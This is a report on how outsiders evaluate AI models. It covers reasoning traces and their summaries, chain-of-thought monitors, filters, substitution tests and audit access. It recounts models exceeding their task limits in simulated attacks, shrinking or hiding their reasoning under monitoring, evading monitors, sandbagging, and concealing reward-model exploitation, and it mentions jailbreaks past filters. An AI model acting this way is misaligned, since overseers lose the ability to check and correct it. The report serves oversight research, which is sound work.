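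OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but it accidentally did so with several models it released, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in them, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

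This is a decent argument for not showing raw reasoning to the public, but a much weaker one for withholding it from outside evaluators, because the company doesn't need to impress them as it does its customers.

### Easier to read, harder to judge

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four texts that could accompany an answer. The questions asked which of the facts in a short passage overlapped in time. The four texts were:

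- the raw chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1
- a summary of it in under 100 words, written by an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini
- a longer explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the question, the reasoning and the answer
- a short, verifiably correct trace that an ordinary program produced by picking out the relevant facts

The researchers recruited 25 people for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and scored them from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

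| Measure | Raw reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Saw no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Found the task mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The raw reasoning scored lowest on every measure of clarity, and the summaries scored far higher. On understanding, the summaries scored nearly as well as the program's trace. The researchers tested for statistical significance only between the raw reasoning and the trace.

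Readers rated the summaries as having fewer missing steps than the original reasoning, even though GPT-4o-mini made each summary by leaving out most of the original. Readers can't notice that a step is missing if the text reads smoothly without it. Raw reasoning is full of false starts and sudden doubts, so it probably looks less complete than it is.

These scores also measure only how well people felt they understood. Nobody tested whether they could spot a mistake, and because GPT-4o-mini worked from reasoning that had led to correct answers, a reader who trusted a summary was unlikely to be wrong.

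Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text. For three of the four, training on the raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy, even though people liked that text least. Raw reasoning was therefore usually better training material than summaries, which supports the companies' fear of distillation.

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider's summary may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how tentative the reasoning was. The summary may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the original doesn't support.

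The hospital engineer's assistant told her that the flaw in her appointment software was of low severity. The model may have found a possible route for an attacker, tried to confirm it, failed because one of her files was missing, and settled on "low". If she saw only a summary, she might read that the model had examined several routes and could not confirm any of them. That would be true, but she would not learn about the missing file, which she could have supplied in a minute.

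A summary may also leave out what a particular reader needs. In the four-text study, GPT-4o-mini's instructions were to summarise key events and outcomes, but an evaluator may care more about a passing remark. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, in a November study, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected a test. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An evaluator with the raw text can count such remarks and treat the test results with more suspicion, but one with only summaries will miss any remarks the summariser left out.

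There is little direct evidence on how much summaries lose. Bhambri and colleagues measured people's impressions. Felder and colleagues, who built the displays of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, found that people described the model's strategy better when they had summaries, but those people could also click through to the original sentences. Neither experiment shows how often a reader of a commercial provider's summary misses something that a reader of the raw text would catch. Li and colleagues argue that the loss matters but leave measuring it to future work.

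### Giving the behaviour away without giving the cause

How useful the raw reasoning text is depends on whether the reader wants faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects what produced the answer, or monitorability, meaning that it lets that particular reader detect a given behaviour.

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting hints. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models test questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Exame reports. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

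An explanation that doesn't mention a hint isn't always unfaithful, though. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures. The low percentages in Anthropic's test may therefore overstate how often explanations are unfaithful.

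A monitor can manage with less than a faithful explanation, since it needs only enough clues to tell whether the model did a certain thing. (In most of this research the monitor is another language model, because no human could read so much text.) OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them, in three designs:

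- **Intervention.** Researchers change one thing in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence of that change in the model's reasoning.
- **Process.** Researchers choose a task with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to tell which one the model took.
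- **Outcome-property.** Researchers can measure the behaviour independently, for example whether a model's code cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, gives the formula for scoring a monitor:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that decides by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags 80% of real cases and leaves alone 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

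In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. More time to think also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. But monitors did badly on one test, which measured whether a model bends its moral judgements to please the user, even when they could read the full reasoning.

OpenAI also tried asking the model questions after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. This comes close to what customers can do, since anyone can ask a model how it reached its answer. The follow-up answers helped monitors less than the new chains of thought that the model wrote while preparing them. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to the user but reveal more in their reasoning. This comparison is the closest these results come to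 measuring what is lost when the reasoning is withheld, and it suggests that a reader who sees only the model's reply to "did you do something sketchy?" is missing the more useful evidence.

Raw reasoning can also help explain why a model misbehaved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity jobs, and in 29.2% of runs the model went outside its task and completed a simulated attack on software suppliers. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. The tool calls alone would have revealed the attack, but not whether the model had overlooked its limits or disregarded them. Astra exceeded its limits much less often when AISI stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits, so unclear wording seems to have contributed too.

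Outsiders can't repeat most of these measurements on closed models. OpenAI compared its models with three from other companies that gave access to the full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Anyone can now run these tests, but they need access to a model's raw reasoning to measure how much it reveals.

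### When the extra text makes things worse

AISI has since found a case where a monitor missed more violations when it could read the reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra, the monitor, checked records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it received only the record of actions and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought, according to Exame.

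OpenAI's system card does not explain why the monitor got worse or how many records the comparison included. The monitor may have accepted a plausible justification for something it should have investigated. People make the same mistake when they already agree with a model's conclusion. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, so AISI had little choice about which models to use.

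This doesn't overturn the December results, which covered far more settings, but it does mean an evaluator who gains access to raw reasoning should test the monitor both with and without it. The two versions may catch different cases, and the evaluator may be better off running both.

Li and colleagues explain why evidence about faithfulness can't replace this sort of test. In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. When they removed the pattern while the model worked, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they removed random patterns. That suggests a link between what the model wrote and what it computed, though the researchers don't claim to show that the whole text is faithful.

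Next, the researchers gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. Its labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across this model and two others, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

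One of the analyses that fooled the jury concerned a program written in C, where a null character marks the end of a piece of text. According to DeepSeek-14B's analysis, a null character inside the text would make the program measure it as too short, reserve too little memory and overflow that memory when copying. This is wrong, though it sounds convincing, because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the measuring function. All three jurors accepted the analysis, while two people who examined it separately rejected it. The jury had all the text it needed but lacked the skill to judge it.

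The second experiment produced the opposite combination. Researchers added an authority's opinion to factual questions, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed as a result. But seven kinds of analysis of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful. A simple rule that used only the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the chain of thought may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success.

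Li and colleagues want anyone making claims about overseeing a model through its reasoning to state which text the monitor read, which behaviour it was looking for, and which links between the two have been tested and which are assumed. This would help readers of safety reports, because a company that says it "monitored the model's reasoning" might mean the raw text or a summary, and the monitor might never have done better than a simple guess.

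### Astra and the shrinking chain of thought

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source of evidence was useful but might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect it. Early results were encouraging. In its December study, OpenAI tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful decline.

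In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their reasoning even when told to. For example, researchers might ask a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning would probably be unable to disguise a plan.

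Six months later, according to Financial Express's report on the system card, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These figures are comparable with each other but not with the 0.3%, because control is easier in shorter texts. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had shown even stronger control, which nobody noticed at its release because the test did not exist yet.

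Astra also sometimes wrote much less when researchers told it that they were monitoring its reasoning. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. Neither a summary nor the raw text can show reasoning that Astra didn't write down.

None of this shows that Astra habitually hides its intentions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's checks raised about half as many serious warnings about Astra's conduct as about GPT-5.6 Sol's. But such results are weaker evidence of good conduct when the model is harder to monitor. We can't tell from these figures alone whether Astra behaved better or the checks caught less of what it did.

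Press reports attributed part of the change to a new design. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites an article in The Information about a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* describes an approach called recurrent depth, in which a model passes a query through several rounds of computation without writing each one out. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) mentions "neuralese", a dense internal code that can replace English. Such reasoning can be faster, but people can't read it.

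Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks OpenAI was about to cross a red line. He points out that, by the company's own admission, better monitoring might have prevented the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some people in the industry seem to share his worry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2025 warning and has cautioned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, as Constantin (2026) relates in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI's critics and its chief scientist therefore agree on the danger to a surprising extent, but they differ over whether a company that sees the danger should still release the model.

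Webtekno reports that three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, have called for more work to keep reasoning monitorable. OpenAI says they broke company policy by sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation. It denies that the dismissals were related to the safety concerns they raised, and agrees that the research should continue.

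Korbak also co-wrote OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November. It tracks two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without a chain of thought, since a model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning may leave nothing to read. The other is controllability, the model's ability to control its chain of thought. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training can do more without writing, and so can models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

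That last finding complicates a result from March, when researchers found that one kind of reinforcement learning cut control by more than a factor of ten. The effect evidently depends on the model or the training, so outsiders can't assume that a new model resembles the last one. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Both abilities are only indirect signs, as OpenAI acknowledges. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor in some separate tests. Being able to rewrite its reasoning also doesn't prove that a model intends to deceive. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released within days of the study, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi concludes that this kind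 of monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. His conclusion is harder to dismiss as a forecast, but it goes too far for the present, since he accepts that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when given both the reasoning and the actions.

Developers have some ways to slow the decline. OpenAI found in December that a smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Running the smaller model this way costs more, and OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax". A business that handles millions of requests would pay it on each one, while its competitors might not pay it at all.

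Training may offer a cheaper remedy. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the chain of thought and Y is the output. H(Y) is how uncertain a reader would be about the output without seeing the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is how uncertain they would be after seeing it. The reward does not involve a monitor, so the model isn't trained against one. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested this training on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. The training may not work on a frontier model that reasons largely without text, because it can only improve reasoning that the model writes.

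OpenAI is also looking at alternatives, including monitoring a model's activations. This could give a company that holds the weights some of the information the text no longer reveals. It wouldn't help an outside evaluator who has the raw chain of thought but no access to the model's internals. Customers are even worse off. If a reasoning summary mentions only two steps, the hospital engineer can't tell whether the model wrote only those two or the summariser left others out.

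## What do filters and unannounced model changes do to what people see?

The answer on the screen can be as hard to interpret as the reasoning behind it. Suppose the hospital engineer asks for her exploit and is told only that the assistant can't help with that. The model may have declined because of its training. A filter may have blocked her request before it reached the model, or blocked the exploit after the model wrote it. The software company's system prompt may forbid security work. Or the model may be unable to write the exploit and have declined without giving that as the reason.

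Her best next step depends on the cause. If a filter stopped her, the hospital can apply for vetted access. If the system prompt stopped her, she can complain to the software company or try another product. If the model lacks the ability, none of these will help.

A weak answer is also ambiguous, and the ambiguity is easier to overlook, because the engineer may blame Fable for a paragraph that Opus 4.8 wrote. This ambiguity distorts an evaluator's measurements, because a test that counts correct answers gives a zero to a refusal, a correct answer that a filter blocked, and a failed attempt alike.

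### A strong model behind a filter, and a weak one without

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Model A can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a filter stops 95% of its correct solutions. The share of tasks on which a tester sees a success is:

0.60 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.03, or 3%

Model B has no filter and solves 3% of the tasks. The other product also scores 3%, though its underlying model is twenty times as capable.

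A tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of seeing only failures, and would then report that the product never succeeded. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs 99 attempts. But even 10,000 attempts would not tell the two models apart, because they would only show more precisely that both products succeed 3% of the time.

The tester might notice that product A refuses a lot. That is a useful clue, but the tester still can't tell how many of the blocked answers were right, and model B might refuse a lot too. If the filter sends blocked requests to a weaker model, the tester may see no refusals.

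With the filter off, ten attempts are nearly always enough. Model A would fail all ten about once in 10,000 tries, whereas model B would do so about three times in four. Charnock and colleagues list this switch among the forms of access an evaluator might receive, along with several others that deal with the remaining causes of a refusal:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse
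- the system prompt, which may forbid the task
- the filter's decision on each request and answer
- the raw chain of thought, which can show whether the model was stuck or holding back

With only the filter's decisions, the tester would know which attempts the filter blocked, but someone would still have to read the blocked drafts to find out whether they would have worked.

An evaluator who wants to know what an ordinary customer can get today should still test the filtered product, and the right figure for both products is 3%. Testing only the bare model would overstate what customers can do and would not show how well the filter works. With results from both tests, the evaluator can calculate that the filter removes 95% of model A's successes.

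The two products differ once someone gets past the filter or the company loosens it, as Anthropic did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If someone finds a way of phrasing requests that gets half of model A's solutions past the filter, that person succeeds on 30% of the tasks, but the same phrasing doesn't help with model B. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with the safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone got round them (a "jailbreak").

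### Are two services running the same model?

Testers don't always know which model they are testing, even with open-weight models. Many companies host these models for customers who lack the hardware, and a host can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights as less precise numbers) or by serving a smaller one without telling customers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check. The tester sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. A simple rule scores how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they match. The test then combines three averages:

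distance = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

P is the trusted copy and Q is the service. S(P, P) is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt. S(Q, Q) is the same average for the service, and S(P, Q) is the average when one answer comes from each. If both run the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Chance alone produces some distance, so the researchers repeatedly compared the trusted copy with itself to work out how much to expect.

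In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against altered models, including quantised ones. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (addresses where software sends requests for a particular model) at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

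All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. One was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, since its answers were also less varied than they should have been, which different sampling settings could explain. Every endpoint at Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

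### When only some of the answers come from a substitute

A host that wants to avoid detection can use a substitute model for only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the equality test on large Llama models with a quantised copy mixed in. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected a substitution about 5% of the time, which is no more than its false positive rate for an honest host.

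Simpler checks were worse at detecting a swapped model. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style scored around 50% at telling original models from quantised copies, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made even that answer wrong. Quantisation barely changed scores on standard tests. Llama 3 70B got 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantised copy got 77.8%. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

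Substitution is also hard to detect because honest hosts don't all run a model the same way. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt. A strict test flags these choices as substitution, while a lenient one may miss real cases.

*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by a company named TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that separates the two. It relies on a difference between them: a setting changes all the answers a little, while a substitute model adds a few answers that look odd on their own. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising that model finds each answer:

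z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer's surprise is high when it contains words to which the claimed model gave low probabilities. The tester first finds the temperature at which the z scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3, and the host fails the test if there are more of them than honest variations of the model would normally produce.

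Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use a test named IRIS, which asks a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, so a classifier can learn to recognise a model from its answers. When a service sends some requests to a substitute model, IRIS can also estimate their share, to within 0.04 if the tester has samples from that substitute.

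| Test | Share of answers replaced | Queries | Chance of detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | All | About 250 | 77% (median) | 5%, set in advance |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 30% | Set by a pilot study | 85% (mean) | 1.7% |
| *API-TAIL* | 10% | 200 | 33% to 100% for the main substitutes | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests faced different models and tasks, and the 85% covers only pairs of models that IRIS had already found it could tell apart. But the results suggest that detecting substitution when only a minority of answers are substituted has become practical since 2025, at least for some pairs. When *API-TAIL* adapted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same honest variations, the adapted test never detected a 10% substitution in the paper's main trials.

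Substitutions are still hard to detect when the two models are closely related. The 33% figure is for Qwen3.6-27B served in place of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. In tests with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* detected the older model 69% of the time when the answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. It almost always detected models from a different family.

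A detected difference doesn't prove dishonesty. IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and the researchers attributed these to quantisation and low-level software. Without an adjustment for penalties on repeated words, *API-TAIL* would have flagged one model developer's own service. Someone who detects a difference therefore has grounds to ask the provider about it, but would need more evidence before demanding a refund.

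Some newer tests ignore the wording of answers. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by the tools it calls in set situations, using the same kind of distance measure as Gao and colleagues. In its makers' tests, it told apart all 630 pairs of model versions.

### Checking a model that only its developer holds

These tests need a trusted reference to compare the service with. *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so no outsider can use it on Claude or GPT-6 Astra. IRIS needs only a trusted service, but for a closed model that means the developer's own. A customer can therefore use IRIS to compare a reseller's Claude with Anthropic's, but has no reference for checking Anthropic's own service.

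Checking resellers is still worthwhile. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. It found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, and examined 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's answers with those of known models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

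In the safety tests, answers ranged from less harmful than the official model's to nearly twice as harmful by the researchers' measure, depending on the service. A paper that used such a service might report a flaw that Gemini doesn't have, or miss one that it does. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but can't prove it. The service can also switch models at any time, so a match today may not hold next week.

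A customer who buys directly from the developer can at least compare how the model behaves now with how it behaved before. Cai and colleagues recount that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tracked ChatGPT's abilities over time in 2023 and drew attention to changes in its behaviour. Such studies repeat a set of short questions and compare the scores. Gao and colleagues object that short questions cover only a small part of what people do with these models, and that a model's most probable answer can stay the same while the range of its answers changes.

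*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper and more sensitive method called B3IT. At a temperature of zero, a model always writes the most probable next token. For most prompts, one token is well ahead, so a small change to the model makes no visible difference. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and even a tiny change can alter which one the model writes. The researchers proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect with an ordinary prompt but, with rare exceptions, as easy as possible to detect with a tied one.

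To find tied prompts, the tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies don't all start with the same token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services the researchers tried. The tester later sends the same prompts again and checks whether the mix of first tokens has changed. Chauvin and colleagues report that their method, B3IT, costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only text, and they tried it on 131 live endpoints.

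Detecting a change is easier still when an API returns the probabilities of its output tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. But Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that Anthropic returned no probabilities, while OpenAI returned those of the top 20 tokens. After researchers used a related setting to reconstruct the full list of probabilities, several large providers removed or restricted that setting. This protected trade secrets but made outside checks somewhat harder.

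These methods can detect a change but not its cause, which might be new weights, new hardware or an edited system prompt. They are also poorly suited to filters that act on particular topics. A tester who sent Fable only requests for coin flips would find the right model every time, even if every one of the engineer's security questions went to Opus 4.8, because a request for a coin flip doesn't look like a biology or cybersecurity question. To detect that kind of routing, testers have to use prompts that resemble the requests that trigger it.

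### Testing a system that keeps moving

Evaluators run into these problems even when nobody is trying to cheat them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published in January for independent audits of AI companies, lists the practical obstacles. Providers short of capacity swap in quantised or weaker models without telling anyone. Providers also introduce new reasoning settings that break an evaluator's assumptions, and they update models in the middle of a test. Very large, slow models time out, and some software bugs appear only after hours of testing. Evaluators also face what the proposal calls "crushingly low rate limits" on how many requests they can send in a given period.

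Rate limits matter because answering many of these questions takes repeated attempts. In the filtered-model example, a tester restricted to 50 attempts had a 22% chance of seeing no success. A tester who also wanted to check for substitution might need another 200 requests before starting on the dangerous tasks.

If a provider updates a model during a test, the result may not describe either version. Suppose an evaluator runs 400 tasks and the provider updates the model halfway through. The old version solves 50% of its tasks and the new one solves 30%, so the evaluator reports 40%, which is wrong for both. An evaluator who knew when the update happened could report a separate score for each version.

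Even a sound evaluation can become outdated when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often change their systems without giving outside evaluators early access to reassess the risks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. They also recommend more automatic monitoring by third parties, and mention stampr-AI, an early project that checks services for changes in their models' fingerprints. Readers can learn from such monitoring that an old report may no longer apply, but not whether the change is dangerous.

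### What providers disclose

Providers could remove much of this uncertainty by saying which model produced an answer and what they had changed. In the 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine hosts disclosed any change that could alter a model's output. Together.ai mentioned quantisation, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, discloses where it sends them, but shadow APIs do not.

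Anthropic is fairly open about its routing policy, since it names Fable's fallback models and has published how often its safeguards trigger on average. A refusal from GPT-6 Astra is less useful to the engineer than an answer from an older model, but she can hardly mistake the refusal for the best GPT-6 Astra can do.

A policy also covers only the changes the company intends. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The bugs went undetected for weeks, so Anthropic couldn't have warned customers about them at the start. xAI's Grok had three incidents that year in which a rogue employee or a bad update changed its system prompt. For both Claude and Grok, the explanations came after people had read the affected answers.

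The engineer needs information about the particular answer she is interpreting rather than about the average request. Cai and colleagues want providers to state the exact model version, including any quantisation. A label on each response could also show whether a filter had intervened and which model took over. The software company would have to pass the label on to her, and she would still rely on the provider to fill it in correctly.

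## How much more can an auditor find with deeper access?

Suppose a provider labelled every response correctly and switched off its filters for outside evaluators. They would still see only how the model answered the requests they had thought to send. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a serious audit. They set out what auditors can do with each kind of access:

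| Access | What auditors can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test questions, write attacks by hand, search for attacks by trial and error, reuse attacks that worked on other models |
| Grey-box | All of that, and use the probabilities of the output words to guide the search |
| White-box | All of that, and calculate attacks from the model's internals, study how it represents ideas, and retrain it |
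| Outside-the-box | Examine the training data, methods and code, and choose tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

### Why replies may not be enough

A language model accepts almost any text, so auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible requests, and they are most likely to miss faults with a narrow trigger. If a model misbehaves only when it reads one five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the phrase is one of 10²⁰ possibilities. Auditors who send a million random requests will almost certainly miss it.

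Auditors with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. They can use these to move towards a failure step by step instead of guessing. Black-box attackers can estimate gradients only slowly, by sending many slightly different requests. Casper and colleagues concede that gradients are harder to use on language models than on image models, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. People who write attacks by hand are still among the best at breaking language models. Researchers also used an open-weight model to develop some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2, so black-box auditors can get part of the benefit of white-box access from someone else's model.

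Black-box tests are also poor at showing that a fault is absent. Suppose auditors worry that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. They can compare its answers to both groups, but a hundred matching pairs don't rule out a difference in the next. With white-box access, they can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to suit them. This is stronger evidence than matching answers, provided the classifier would have detected the information if it were there.

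Auditors who can retrain a model sometimes need only a few examples to reveal abilities that its refusals conceal. Others could do the same if the weights leak or if customers can retrain the model. Documents help auditors decide where to look. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, auditors can test for biases common there.

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much more auditors find by using them. They also say that deeper access is necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

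### A model with a hidden objective

Measuring what auditors find requires a model with a fault that the researchers know about but the auditors don't. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built such a model and ran the audit as a game.

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases that lead them to overrate certain answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a "red team" that trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, and then trained it not to reveal this. For example, if a reward model overrated long answers, the language model would pad its answers whether or not that helped the user, and would not disclose why.

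Several "blue teams", who did not know the objective, then audited the model. The methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which help people make sense of a model's internals) and analysis of the training data. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The team that failed could use the model only through an API, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

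The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the data, so the game may be better evidence for outside-the-box access than for white-box access. There were also only four teams. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team.

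Training data is probably so useful in a game like this because teaching a model not to reveal an objective doesn't change the documents that taught it the objective. Auditors of a frontier model would have to search far more text, and a fault that arose by accident might not appear in any document.

In another game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough there either.

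### An exchange rate for access

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate the resources that such games mix together. They varied three things:

- **Access.** The auditor sees only the model's output, then also its probabilities or raw score, then also its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The layers become available one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
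- **Data.** The auditor gets more or fewer of the model's responses to study.
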